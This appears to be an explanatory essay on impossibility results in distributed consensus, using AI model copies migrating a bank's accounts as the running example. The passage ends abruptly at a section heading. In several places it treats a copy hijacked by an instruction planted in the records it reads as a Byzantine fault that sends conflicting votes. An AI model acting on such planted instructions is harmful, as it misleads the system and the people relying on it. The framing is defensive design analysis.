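# Consensus impossibility results and the coordination of AI copies

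## What agreement among AI copies means and how an impossibility proof works

Consensus is the task of getting several computers that can communicate only by sending messages to agree on one value. It is a central problem in distributed computing, the branch of computer science that studies such groups of machines. Since the 1970s, researchers have proved that under certain conditions no procedure can guarantee consensus. Their proofs apply to running copies of an AI model as well as to database servers, because each copy can also use only its own inputs, its own memory and the messages it receives.

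Suppose a bank runs 1,000 copies of one AI model, 250 in each of four data centres, and wants them to move its customer accounts to a new system overnight. Each copy is responsible for a share of the accounts, which it checks shortly before the move and then votes "start" or "cancel". If all 1,000 copies start, the bank uses the new system in the morning. If all cancel, it stays on the old one and tries again the next night. If 750 start and 250 cancel, the bank has two sets of records that do not match. Database engineers call this all-or-nothing choice transaction commit. Every machine that took part in a transaction must install the results, or every one must discard them. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, the 1985 paper in which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published one of the best-known impossibility proofs, uses transaction commit as its motivating case.

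The problem remains even when the members are copies of one model with one goal. They share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, but their inputs differ. Copy 17 finds a corrupted file in its slice while copy 618 finds nothing wrong. Copy 302 has an hour-old note in its memory that the network team wanted a postponement. An attacker may have planted an instruction in the records that copy 803 reads. The shared goal does not solve the problem either, since a copy whose goal is to do whatever the others do still has to find out what that is. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) builds its theory on the premise that a processor's actions can depend only on its local information, meaning what it started with and what it has observed since. Copies of one model may well coordinate better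 than 1,000 people would, because each can predict how another would react to a given input, but only if it knows what input the other received.

### The three conditions

*Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, by Gilbert and Lynch, gives the usual definition of consensus. Each member of a group begins with its own value. A protocol is the rule that determines what each member sends and decides, given what it has received, and it must meet three conditions. Agreement means that all members output the same value. Validity means that this value was the input of at least one member. Termination means that every member eventually outputs a value. Where members may fail, the conditions apply only to the correct members, those that follow the protocol, because a broken or hijacked member can't be made to meet them.

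Consensus is difficult only because it requires agreement, validity and termination together. Suppose three copies have the inputs "start", "start" and "cancel". Without the agreement condition, each copy can output its own input without sending any messages. Without validity, the designers can make every copy always output "cancel", which guarantees agreement but means the bank never migrates. Without termination, the copies can wait forever, and they never decide differently because they never decide at all.

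Validity is the condition that varies most from paper to paper. The bank would want a strict version, in which a single "cancel" vote calls off the move, and the move goes ahead if every vote is "start" and nothing fails. Fischer and colleagues required much less, only that "start" and "cancel" each be the outcome of some possible run. The weaker requirement makes the impossibility proof stronger, because if no protocol can meet it, none can meet the bank's. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, recalls that she and her co-authors weakened the condition after the fact, which made the theorem strong enough to cover commit protocols.

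No version of validity requires a wise decision. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe computers as generals, some of whom are traitors. They wanted to require that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but found this hard to formalise because it needs a precise definition of a bad plan. They settled for having every loyal general work from the same set of reports and combine them by a robust method, such as a majority vote. So if all 1,000 copies misread the state of the accounts in the same way and all start, they have fully reached consensus, even though the result is a disaster for the bank.

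Agreement and validity are what Gilbert and Lynch call safety properties, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Termination is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. A safety violation occurs at a specific moment, as when copy 12 started and copy 640 cancelled at seven seconds past two, and no later message can undo it. A liveness violation can't be observed at any particular moment, because a group that has not decided yet may still decide later. Termination sets no deadline, but a real bank has one, and as Gilbert and Lynch remark, a response that comes late enough is as bad as none. Deciding by a deadline is a stricter requirement than deciding eventually, so a proof that rules out an eventual decision also rules out a decision by three in the morning.

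### Faults and delays

In a crash fault, the mildest kind of failure, a member stops, possibly halfway through sending a round of messages, and sends nothing more. A Byzantine fault, named after Lamport's generals, puts no limit on the member's behaviour. The member may send garbage, or follow the protocol for an hour and then go silent. It may also tell 500 copies "start" and the other 499 "cancel", which researchers call equivocation. The member need not be malicious. A damaged memory chip could cause this, and so could the planted instruction that copy 803 reads.

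Any protocol breaks down if enough members fail, as Fischer and colleagues point out, so designers fix two numbers in advance: n, the size of the group, and f, the largest number of faulty members the protocol must tolerate. With n = 1,000 and f = 1, the bank requires 999 copies to reach consensus whatever happens to the remaining one. The network can also fail. It may lose single messages, or a cable break may cut off one data centre's 250 copies from the other 750, which is called a partition.

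Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* defines timing models by two limits, one on how long a message can take and one on how much faster one processor can run than another. In a synchronous system, both limits exist and the protocol can rely on their values. An asynchronous system has neither limit. In a partially synchronous system, either the limits exist but nobody knows them in advance, or they are known but hold only from some unknown moment on.

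These models differ in how much a member can conclude from silence. Suppose that every message arrives within two seconds and every working copy answers within one. A copy that has asked another for its vote and heard nothing after five seconds can conclude that the other has crashed. Without these limits, it can't tell whether the other copy has crashed or is only slow, and the theorem of Fischer and colleagues rests on this uncertainty. The limit on answering time is hard to set for language models, because one copy may reply in a second while another, with a harder input, reasons for minutes. Under partial synchrony, a copy can guess a limit and double it whenever it turns out too short, but it can never be sure that the current guess is long enough.

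### Runs that look the same

In 1989 Lynch surveyed the literature and found over 100 impossibility proofs, all based on one idea: if a process sees the same thing in two runs, it will behave the same way in both. Researchers call such runs indistinguishable to that process. To prove a task impossible, they suppose that some protocol performs it, then construct two runs that are indistinguishable to one process even though the task requires it to act differently in each. The process acts the same way in both runs, so it must be wrong in at least one, and the protocol cannot exist.

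A small case is enough to see this work from start to finish. Copies A and B sit in different data centres, a message between them takes 100 milliseconds, and the bank insists on a decision within 50. Nothing is faulty. There are three runs to consider:

- In the all-start run, both copies have the input "start". Validity requires both to start.
- In the all-cancel run, both have the input "cancel". Validity requires both to cancel.
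- In the mixed run, A has "start" and B has "cancel". No message arrives before the deadline, so B has exactly the evidence that it had in the all-cancel run, and it cancels. Agreement now requires A to cancel as well. But A has exactly the evidence that it had in the all-start run, and it starts.

No protocol can both meet the bank's deadline and guarantee consensus, even though A and B are identical. A can work out what B would do with either input, but not which input B received.

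The deeper theorems are harder to prove because the runs that require opposite decisions often differ in ways every member can see. One common solution is to connect them through a chain of intermediate runs in which each neighbouring pair looks the same to at least one member. That member must decide the same way in both runs, and all members must agree within each run, so the decision must be the same throughout the chain. This contradicts validity, which requires opposite decisions at the two ends.

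Greater intelligence does not affect this part of the argument. A member's action is F(h), where h is everything the member has received and remembered, and F is its entire way of turning that history into an action. If h is the same in two runs, F(h) is the same too. This holds for every F, including that of an extremely capable model. Fischer and colleagues allowed their imaginary processes unlimited storage, infinitely many internal states, and any amount of calculation in a single step.

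Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show perfect reasoners stuck in this way. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer truthfully and at the same moment. Alice considers what Bob would say if she were clean. He would see no mud, have no reason to suspect himself, and answer no. He would also answer no if she were muddy, so she learns nothing from his answer, however many times their father asks.

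Now suppose the father first announces that at least one child is muddy, which both children can already see. If Alice were clean, Bob would answer yes to the first question. He answers no, so at the second question Alice can prove that she is muddy. The announcement turned a fact that each child knew into common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end), so Bob's "no" now distinguishes the case where Alice is muddy from the case where she is clean. Halpern and Moses add that telling each child privately would not have helped.

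Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one history can lead to different actions. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability* (Goren, Moses and Spiegelman, 2021) notes that the vast majority of proofs in the field apply only to deterministic algorithms, and extends the method to randomised ones. With random choices, identical evidence fixes the probability of each action but not which action is taken. The 50-millisecond result still holds. To be certain of starting in the all-start run, A must start with probability 1, and because it has the same evidence in the mixed run, it starts with probability 1 there too. Some other impossibility results no longer fully hold, and Lynch mentions randomised protocols that never violate safety and reach a decision with probability 1.

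### Every run, most runs

An impossibility theorem of this kind shows that every protocol fails in at least one permitted run, but not how often such runs occur. A protocol that fails once in ten billion nights is as unable to give the guarantee as one that fails every other night. Fischer and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that their result does not show such problems to be unsolvable in practice. They took it as a reason to look for more realistic timing models and less stringent requirements.

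Engineers did both. *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), a prize citation from the research conference DISC, credits Dwork and colleagues with helping people understand that a system can keep safety at all times and make progress in stable periods. Gilbert and Lynch report that most practical consensus systems assume a network that is unreliable for a while and then becomes stable. For the bank, this would mean that the copies might stay undecided on a night when the network was unreliable, but no copy would start while another cancelled. Lynch describes system designers who were surprised to learn that the guarantee they believed their system provided was impossible. They kept the project and used the theorem to clarify their claims.

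Researchers often imagine that an adversary chooses the run by deciding which messages to delay and which members to break. A bad run is rare under ordinary conditions and may require an extremely unlikely coincidence to happen by accident, but an attacker who understands the protocol and controls part of the network may be able to cause one on purpose.

Whether a theorem matters for a given system therefore depends on whether the theorem's assumptions permit the runs that the system can meet. Lamport and colleagues warn that they know of no area of computer science or mathematics in which informal reasoning is more likely to lead to errors, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusions. Four results have become the standard reference points, including the two generals problem, the CAP theorem and the FLP theorem. The two generals problem goes back to a 1978 work by Gray.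 The CAP theorem, whose letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, goes back to an idea that Eric Brewer introduced in 2000. The FLP theorem is named after Fischer, Lynch and Paterson.

| Result | Assumptions | What no protocol can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Two generals problem | Two correct members; the network may lose any message | Consensus between the two |
| Byzantine generals problem | Synchronous system; every message arrives and its receiver knows the sender; messages carry no signatures; up to f of the n members are Byzantine | Consensus among the correct members, if n is at least 3 and at most 3f |
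| FLP theorem | Asynchronous system; every message arrives eventually; members are deterministic; one member may crash | Safety together with a decision in every run |
| CAP theorem | Servers maintain one shared value that clients read and write; the network may lose messages or split | A response to every request, with every response correct |

The CAP theorem concerns keeping one shared value up to date, which is an easier task than those in the other theorems. Gilbert and Lynch note that consensus is provably harder, so a partition that prevents this task also prevents consensus. The FLP theorem does not follow from the CAP theorem, because FLP assumes a network that never loses a message. Gilbert and Lynch add that the CAP theorem does not immediately follow from FLP either.

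## What lost messages and broken links rule out

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the two generals problem in 1975, in a paper on network communications, as a story about two groups of gangsters. Gray's notes of 1978 gave it its name. In the version that Halpern and Moses use, two divisions of an army camp on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions win if they attack at the same time, but either one loses if it attacks alone. The generals start with no plan to attack and can communicate only by messenger. The messenger needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured on the way. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

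Suppose General A sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so A will not attack yet. B therefore sends the messenger back with a confirmation, which also arrives, but B doesn't know that it did. If the enemy had caught the messenger on the way back, A would be staying in camp, and B would have seen nothing different. So B needs A to confirm the confirmation, and then A needs to know whether that message arrived. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

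A more general proof covers every protocol, not just this way of exchanging confirmations. Suppose a protocol exists under which the generals sometimes attack and neither ever attacks alone. Among all the runs in which they attack, take one in which the fewest messages arrive. At least one must arrive, because without any messages the generals have no plan and stay in camp. Say the last message to arrive went from A to B. A second run is identical up to that point, but the enemy captures this last messenger and everyone who sets out later. A receives the same messages in both runs, so A attacks in both. B must then attack in the second run too, since neither general ever attacks alone. The generals have now attacked with one message fewer than the minimum, which is a contradiction, so no such protocol exists.

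Under any protocol that rules out a lone attack, neither general ever attacks, even on a night when every messenger gets through. Halpern and Moses show that this remains true if the generals don't have to attack at the same moment and require only that, whenever one attacks, the other eventually does too.

AI copies with votes to cast are in a slightly different position, because the decision has to depend on those votes. Kuhn (2015), in *Distributed Systems*, a set of lecture slides, proves a version for this case. Two copies each have the input "start" or "cancel". If both have "cancel", they must cancel. If both have "start" and every message arrives, they must start. The proof is a chain of runs:

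1. Both copies have "cancel" and no message arrives, so both cancel.
2. The inputs change to "start", first A's and then B's, and still no message arrives. As in the example with the 50-millisecond deadline, each change is invisible to the other copy, so both must still cancel.
3. The lost messages come back one at a time, earliest first. Each one changes what its receiver sees, but its sender sees the same as before and still cancels, so the receiver must cancel too.

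At the end of the chain, both copies have "start" and every message has arrived, yet the copies cancel, which the rules forbid. Kuhn notes that the proof extends to any number of copies.

### More messengers

*Distributed Consensus with Link Failures* (Almeida, 2013) divides the ways around the result into two kinds. Designers can assume more, for instance that messages get lost with a known probability, or they can require less, for instance by accepting an occasional disagreement. The most common remedy does both. General A sends six messengers and attacks at dawn whatever happens, and B attacks if at least one of them arrives. If each messenger has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all six fail with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With twelve messengers the risk is one in a trillion. More messengers can make the risk small enough to accept, but never zero.

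A might wait for a confirmation to avoid even this risk. B then attacks as soon as one of the six messengers arrives, and B sends six back. A attacks only if at least one of these arrives. A now never attacks alone, but B does if the message gets through and all six confirmations fail. The chance of this is again about one in a million, so the confirmation moves the risk from A to B without reducing it much.

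The calculation also depends heavily on messengers being lost independently. If the enemy closes the whole valley one night in a hundred, then under the first scheme A attacks alone at least one night in a hundred, however many messengers it sends. Similarly, repeating a message six times over the same cable between two data centres doesn't help when someone cuts the cable.

In *A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols*, Varghese and Lynch (1992) replaced chance with an adversary who destroys messages. The adversary chooses which ones before the run begins and can't read them. The generals can flip coins, and both send a message in each of R rounds. If either general is against attacking, neither may attack, and if both are in favour and every message arrives, both must attack. In all other cases the generals may disagree with probability at most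 ε, whatever the adversary does. Varghese and Lynch found a protocol that achieves ε = 1/R, and proved that no protocol can get ε below 1/(R + 1).

The protocol hides from the adversary which message matters. Each general keeps a count of how far the confirmations have gone. The count starts at 0, rises to 1 when he hears from the other general, rises to 2 when he hears that the other has reached 1, and so on. The two counts never differ by more than one, because a general reaches 5 only by hearing that the other has reached 4. Before the first round, A secretly draws a whole number from 1 to R and includes it in every message. After the last round, a general attacks if he knows the number, knows that both are in favour, and has a count at least as high as the number. If every message arrives, both counts reach R and both generals attack. They disagree only if one count has reached the number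 and the other is one short of it. For any set of messages the adversary destroys, at most one of the R possible numbers leads to disagreement, so the chance of disagreement is at most 1/R.

The lower limit follows from how likely a general can be to attack at each count. A general at 0 has heard nothing, so as far as he knows, the other general may oppose the attack and be certain to stay in camp. He can therefore attack with probability at most ε if the risk of disagreement is to stay within ε. A general at 1 can't rule out that the other is still at 0, so his probability can be at most ε higher, or 2ε. By the same reasoning, a general at R attacks with probability at most (R + 1)ε. But he must attack with certainty when every message arrives, so (R + 1)ε is at least 1.

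The effort needed to make disagreement unlikely depends heavily on whether messages are lost independently or to an adversary. With independent losses of 10%, six messengers reduce the risk to one in a million. Reaching the same risk against the adversary takes at least 999,999 rounds, which is more than a day if each round takes 100 milliseconds. With ten rounds, the adversary can cause a disagreement at least one time in eleven. Each extra messenger divides the risk from independent losses by ten, whereas halving the risk from the adversary takes about twice as many rounds.

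### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses use common knowledge to explain the generals' failure. They prove that under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Suppose A attacks. A's action depends only on what A has seen, so A attacks in every run where it has seen the same things. Since the protocol is correct, B attacks in all those runs too. A can therefore be certain that both are attacking, and so can B. This holds in every run of the protocol, so each can also be certain that the other is certain, and so on without end.

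Messages that may get lost cannot produce common knowledge. When A's first message arrives, B knows the plan. When the confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows the plan. Each delivery adds at most one level. In the muddy children puzzle, the children need only k levels if k of them are muddy. The generals can reach any level if enough messages get through, but no level is high enough for them to attack. Halpern and Moses prove in general that if any message may get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. For example, if both generals can see a perfectly shared clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

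Common knowledge can't be reached through unreliable communication because it must arise for everyone at once. If A knows that a fact is common knowledge, then it is, and so B must know it at the same moment. The infinite number of levels is not the obstacle. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) cites a proof that in a system whose members have finitely many possible states, common knowledge is equivalent to some large but finite level. Unreliable communication prevents the members from reaching that level too.

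Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when no messages get lost. Suppose Alice sends Bob an undated message, and both know that messages always arrive within one second. After one second, Alice knows that Bob has the message. Bob can't tell whether it arrived at once or took the whole second, so he must wait another second to be sure that Alice knows he has it. Alice doesn't know when Bob's wait began, so she must wait even longer to know that he is sure. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never reach it. The same is true if messages arrive within a nanosecond. But if Alice and Bob share an exact clock and the message says that she sent it at noon, then at one second past noon it becomes common knowledge that she sent it.

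Real clocks are never perfectly synchronized, so strictly speaking, neither computers nor two people shaking hands on a deal can gain new common knowledge. Yet people and computers reach agreements all the time. One of two explanations Fagin and colleagues give is that small differences in timing often don't matter to the task. In the muddy children puzzle, if each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what the father says, the children still give the right answers, and it is harmless to describe them as having common knowledge. The differences would matter if the children had to answer at exactly the same moment.

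The other explanation is that most tasks need a weaker form of coordination. The bank's copies, for example, could probably start a few seconds apart without harm. Halpern and Moses define a weaker form of common knowledge for each weaker form of coordination. In one, everyone comes to know the fact within a fixed time of each other, and in another, everyone comes to know it eventually. The table shows which forms two members can achieve if neither fails and they have no plan beforehand.

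| What the network guarantees | Acting at the same instant | Acting within a fixed time of each other | If one acts, the other acts eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any message may get lost | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Every message arrives, but with no time limit | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Every message arrives within a known time; clocks are not exact | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
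| Every message arrives within a known time; both share an exact clock | Possible | Possible | Possible |

If messages arrive within a known time, A can send the order and attack immediately, and B can attack when the order arrives. B then attacks later than A, but by no more than that known time. Databases allow a similar gap when several sites record a transaction. During this gap, which Halpern and Moses call a window of vulnerability, the sites' histories contradict one another until the last site has recorded the transaction.

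Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, argue that simultaneity was never essential to common knowledge, and offer a new definition without it. In their main example, a general learns around noon whether conditions will be good for an attack at sundown. She sends an emissary to the second general. The emissary always arrives, but may take from one to two hours. Each army needs at least an hour to prepare, and the generals have no accurate clocks and can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown. Under the usual definition, they do not reach common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But an obvious plan works. The first general starts preparing when she sends the emissary, the second starts when the emissary arrives, and both attack at sundown.

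The new definition ties each general's knowledge to an event instead of a shared moment. The first general, as she sends the emissary, knows that the second, as she receives him, knows that the first, as she sent him, knew that conditions were good, and so on. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending a message creates this kind of common knowledge of its content exactly when, in every possible run, either the sending and the receipt both happen or neither does, however long the delay between them. This recovers much of what uncertain timing seemed to rule out, but nothing that lost messages rule out, because if the emissary may fail to arrive, the sending can happen without the receipt. A high probability of delivery isn't enough, as in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's email game, where each message has a small chance of getting lost.

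### A cut link and a stolen card

The two generals can always avoid disaster by staying in camp. Services that have to answer their customers may have no such safe option, and the CAP theorem applies to them. Suppose two copies in different data centres keep a record of whether a customer's card is active or blocked. Bank staff can ask either copy to change the record, and shops can ask either copy whether the card is currently active.

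Gilbert and Lynch define consistency for such a service as atomicity. Every operation must appear to happen at a single instant between the request and the response, so clients see the same results as if one server handled all requests one at a time. Availability means that every request eventually receives a response. No service can guarantee both if the network may lose messages.

In the proof, the link between the copies is cut while the card is active. The customer reports the card stolen, and an employee asks copy A to block it. A must eventually respond and will never receive anything from B, so at some point A confirms the block. A shop then asks B about the card. B has the same evidence it would have if nobody had reported the card stolen. In that case B would eventually have to answer, and the only correct answer would be "active", so B gives that answer here too. It is wrong because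 A confirmed the block before the shop asked.

A delay can have the same effect as a broken link. If B waits for a while and then answers, a message from A that takes slightly longer will arrive too late to correct the answer, even though the network lost nothing. Gilbert and Lynch conclude that where message delays have no known limit, a service can't guarantee that its wrong answers will occur only during real partitions.

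So while the link is down, B has two options. It can stop answering, and then shops can't accept any cards that depend on B, including the great majority that aren't stolen. Or it can answer from the last record it has, and then a thief may be able to use a blocked card. Gilbert and Lynch describe systems of both kinds. Many of Google's systems use its Chubby service to share small files and to decide which program may use a resource. Chubby always gives correct answers and is as responsive as the network allows. This design suits servers in a single data centre, where partitions are rare. Caches that store copies of web pages near their readers respond quickly but sometimes serve an old version. A large system can also mix the two approaches. For example, the bank could approve a small purchase from B's last record and refuse a large one.

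In a bigger group, some copies may be able to carry on safely. Suppose the bank's copies accept a change only when a majority of all 1,000 has recorded it, and answer a question only after consulting a majority. Any two majorities share at least two copies, so the majority consulted will always include a copy that has recorded the latest change. If a partition separates 250 copies from the other 750, the larger group still has a majority and can continue, but the smaller group must stop. If all four data centres lose contact with each other, each has only 250 copies and the whole service stops. This assumes that no copy lies about its records.

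The bank's service is unavailable under the CAP theorem's definition even in the first case, because 250 working copies don't answer. Customers may notice nothing if their requests go to the other 750. Martin Kleppmann's *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) argues that definitions like this make the theorem a poor guide to real systems. Engineers usually measure availability as the percentage of requests that a service handles successfully within a reasonable time. The theorem's version has no time limit, so a service that takes a week to respond still counts as available. Kleppmann points out that the proof therefore works only if a partition can last forever. If every partition eventually ends, B can wait for the link to return and then answer correctly, which makes the service both consistent and available.

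He also objects that the theorem covers only one very strict form of consistency, when many databases offer something weaker. He suggests asking how much network delay slows each operation. With the strict form, both reading and writing take longer as delays grow. With some of the weaker forms, a server can do both immediately, using only its own records, and update the other servers later.

Kleppmann is right that the theorem doesn't show which of two databases will serve customers better. His point about endless partitions matters less for the shop, which can wait a few seconds at most. When there is a deadline, a proof needs only a partition that outlasts it. If the link is down for longer than those few seconds, B has the same evidence in both runs until its time is up, and has to answer or refuse without knowing about the theft.

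### Tasks without the choice

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") identifies the tasks that a cut-off group can keep working on without risking a mistake. *Keeping CALM* (2020), by Hellerstein and Alvaro, explains the theorem. Hellerstein proposed it as a conjecture in 2010, and Ameloot, Neven and Van den Bussche proved it soon afterwards for a formal model of networked databases.

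A task is monotonic if additional input can add to the output but never make any of it wrong. In symbols, if the set of inputs S is contained in T, then the output P(S) is contained in P(T). The theorem is that a task has a consistent, coordination-free distributed solution if and only if it is monotonic. Coordination here means members waiting to make sure that nothing relevant is still on its way. Consistency means that members produce the same final results regardless of the order in which messages arrive.

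Detecting a deadlock is monotonic. Suppose copy 12 is waiting for a file that copy 640 has locked, and copy 640 is waiting for one that copy 12 has locked. Neither can continue until someone intervenes. Any copy that learns of both waits can report the deadlock immediately, because nothing it learns later about other copies can make the report false. During a partition, some deadlocks may go unnoticed for a time, but every report is correct.

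Deleting unused files is not monotonic. A copy may delete a file only if no other copy still needs it. Suppose it asks 999 others and 998 reply that they don't need the file. The last one may be cut off by a broken link and still need it, so the copy has to wait or risk deleting a file that is in use.

Whether a task is monotonic often depends on its wording. "Collect every reason to cancel the move" is monotonic, so each data centre can work on its list during a partition and combine it with the others' afterwards. "Start if nobody has a reason to cancel" is not, since one late report can make a correct decision wrong. Designers can therefore avoid much of the coordination by separating the two tasks, but the final decision still needs it. The CALM theorem doesn't contradict the CAP theorem, because the two define consistency differently. A correct but incomplete list is consistent in the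 CALM sense, but CAP consistency requires every answer to include the latest completed change.

### Plans made before the link breaks

It matters that the generals in the original problem start without a plan, because messages that may get lost can't create common knowledge but leave intact any that already exists. Halpern and Moses mention information that designers put into processors before they join the system. Similarly, all copies of an AI model can begin with the same instructions. If their clocks also agree closely enough, they can follow the instruction "start the move at two" without exchanging any messages, even if a partition separates them at one o'clock.

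The first two steps of Kuhn's chain show that two groups that have lost all contact can be sure to agree only if their plan ignores what they find out. Such a plan can't respond to something that only one group learns.

Every plan that does use new information must therefore specify what a group does when no message comes, and either choice can fail. If the rule is "start at two unless someone cancels", copy 17 may find a corrupted file and cancel, but a data centre that doesn't get the message will start anyway. If the rule is "start only when an order comes", the order may reach only three of the four data centres. The bank can choose which error to risk, and can make that error unlikely by sending each message several times.

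Advance plans are better at making both sides stop. Halpern and Moses describe a protocol for two members with synchronised clocks, in which each message either arrives within one tick or is lost. Each member sends "OK" at every tick, as long as it has received every "OK" due by then. If the network loses one, its intended receiver sends nothing at the next tick, and the other member notices the missing message one tick later. With a tick of one second, two data centres could stop their joint work within about a second of each other, even if the link had failed in only one direction. This works because the signal to stop is the absence of a message, which the network can't lose. The protocol may produce false alarms, but these only cause unnecessary stops.

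The same protocol can't start the move safely. The copies could agree to start at two o'clock provided that every "OK" has arrived by then. But if the network loses the last "OK", its sender starts and its intended receiver cancels, as with the generals' last messenger.

A plan can also divide authority in advance. Suppose a customer can spend £1,000, and the bank allows each of its four data centres to approve £250 of this on its own. Even if all four are cut off from one another, they can't approve more than £1,000 in total. But a centre may have to refuse a £300 purchase even when the customer has spent nothing.

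Engineers divide authority over time in a similar way, using temporary permissions called leases. Data centre B, for example, may have sole control of payments until five past two and must stop then unless it has received an extension. If A loses contact with B, it stops sending extensions, waits until the lease has run out, and takes over. If their clocks can differ by up to one second, A waits one second longer. This works whether B has crashed or only lost its connection, because B will have stopped in either case. A lease keeps A and B from being in charge at the same time, as long as their clocks stay within that limit. It can't ensure that either both move the accounts or neither does, because that still depends on each side receiving the other's vote.

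## What compromised members rule out

Even on a network that delivers every message on time, the bank has to worry about copy 803, which has read a planted instruction and may now tell some copies "start" and others "cancel". Engineers at the research institute SRI met the same problem in the 1970s while designing SIFT, an aircraft control computer that had to keep working when some of its processors failed. They first assumed that the processors could settle differences by majority vote, but a faulty processor can report different values to different voters, who then count different votes. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) worked out how many processors are needed to reach agreement despite such faults. Tolerating one faulty processor takes four processors in total, although Lamport recalls in his notes on the paper that most people had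 previously thought three were enough.

Lamport had noticed how much attention a puzzle about dining philosophers attracted because it came with a story, so in 1982 Lamport and colleagues retold their problem as one about generals. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants. Some of the generals may be traitors, possibly including the commander, and nobody knows which. A solution has to meet two conditions, which the paper calls IC1 and IC2 (for "interactive consistency"):

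- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

The bank's copies have no commander, and each has its own vote. They can still use a solution to the generals' problem by taking turns as commander, each sending the order "use this as my vote". After 1,000 turns, all correct copies have the same list of 1,000 votes and can apply the same rule to it. The list doesn't reveal which copies are faulty, and a faulty copy's entry can be anything.

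Faulty copies can influence the result even with a common list. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision is a bad one. This is less reassuring when there are many traitors. Suppose 333 of the 1,000 copies are compromised and all vote "cancel". If 499 of the 667 correct copies vote "start" and 168 vote "cancel", the move loses by 499 votes to 501, although about three quarters of the correct copies voted for it. Under the bank's stricter rule, any "cancel" vote calls off the move, so copy 803 can stop it every night while sending every copy the same vote.

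### Three generals and one traitor

The impossibility result applies to what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages. Every message arrives unaltered, its receiver knows who sent it, and a general can tell when an expected message has not been sent. But the sender completely controls the message's contents. If Lieutenant 2 reports an order from the commander, Lieutenant 1 cannot verify that the commander gave Lieutenant 2 that order.

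It is generous to assume that a general can detect a missing message and be sure who sent each one he receives. To detect a missing message, he needs a known limit on delivery time and a clock that roughly agrees with the sender's. To be sure who sent a message, he needs a direct line or something equally reliable. If copies of an AI model send all their messages through one shared service, a compromised service can impersonate any of them, so the designers have to count the service as a possible traitor too.

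With three generals, one traitor is enough to make the problem unsolvable. Consider what Lieutenant 1 sees in two situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and claims that his order was to retreat. By IC2, Lieutenant 1 must attack.
- The commander is a traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports this.

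Lieutenant 1 has the same evidence in both situations, so he must attack in the second one as well. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his own order to retreat, since for all he knows the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, which breaks IC1.

This argument doesn't cover longer conversations, but Pease and colleagues proved that even infinitely many rounds of messages could not expose the traitor. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a simpler proof that works by making copies. It starts by supposing that three programs, A, B and C, can reach consensus whenever at most one of them is faulty. Validity here means that if all correct members have the same input, they must decide on it. The proof then runs each program twice and connects the six processes in a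 ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′ and back to A. Each process has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, so it behaves as it would in a group of three. A, B and C get the input "start", and A′, B′ and C′ get the input "cancel".

- B and C see what they would see in a group of three with a faulty A, one that acts like A towards B and like A′ towards C. Both have the input "start", so both must start.
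- A′ and B′ see what they would see in a group of three with a faulty C. Both have the input "cancel", so both must cancel.
- C and A′ see what they would see in a group of three with a faulty B. They must therefore make the same decision, but C starts and A′ cancels.

So the three programs cannot exist. The contradiction comes from the three ordinary groups, each with one faulty member, and the proof doesn't require the ring to reach consensus. The lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) explain that a proof may put the processes into another arrangement as long as it doesn't assume that they work correctly there.

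Accepting a small difference between the generals' times of attack doesn't help against traitors, though it did help when delivery times were uncertain. Lamport and colleagues consider a commander who sends a time instead of an order. All loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he gave. Suppose three generals could do this despite one traitor. They could then also agree on whether to attack at all, by letting one o'clock stand for "attack" and two o'clock for "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who ends up with 1:50 or later retreats. Anyone in between asks the other lieutenant and copies his decision, or retreats if the other is undecided too.

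If the commander is loyal, both lieutenants' times are within ten minutes of the one he sent, so a loyal lieutenant decides correctly without asking the other. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants' times are at most ten minutes apart, so one can't attack while the other retreats. Either they have already made the same decision, or at least one of them asks the other and they then agree. This procedure would solve the original problem for three generals, which is impossible, so agreeing on an approximate time must be impossible too.

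### Why a third is too many

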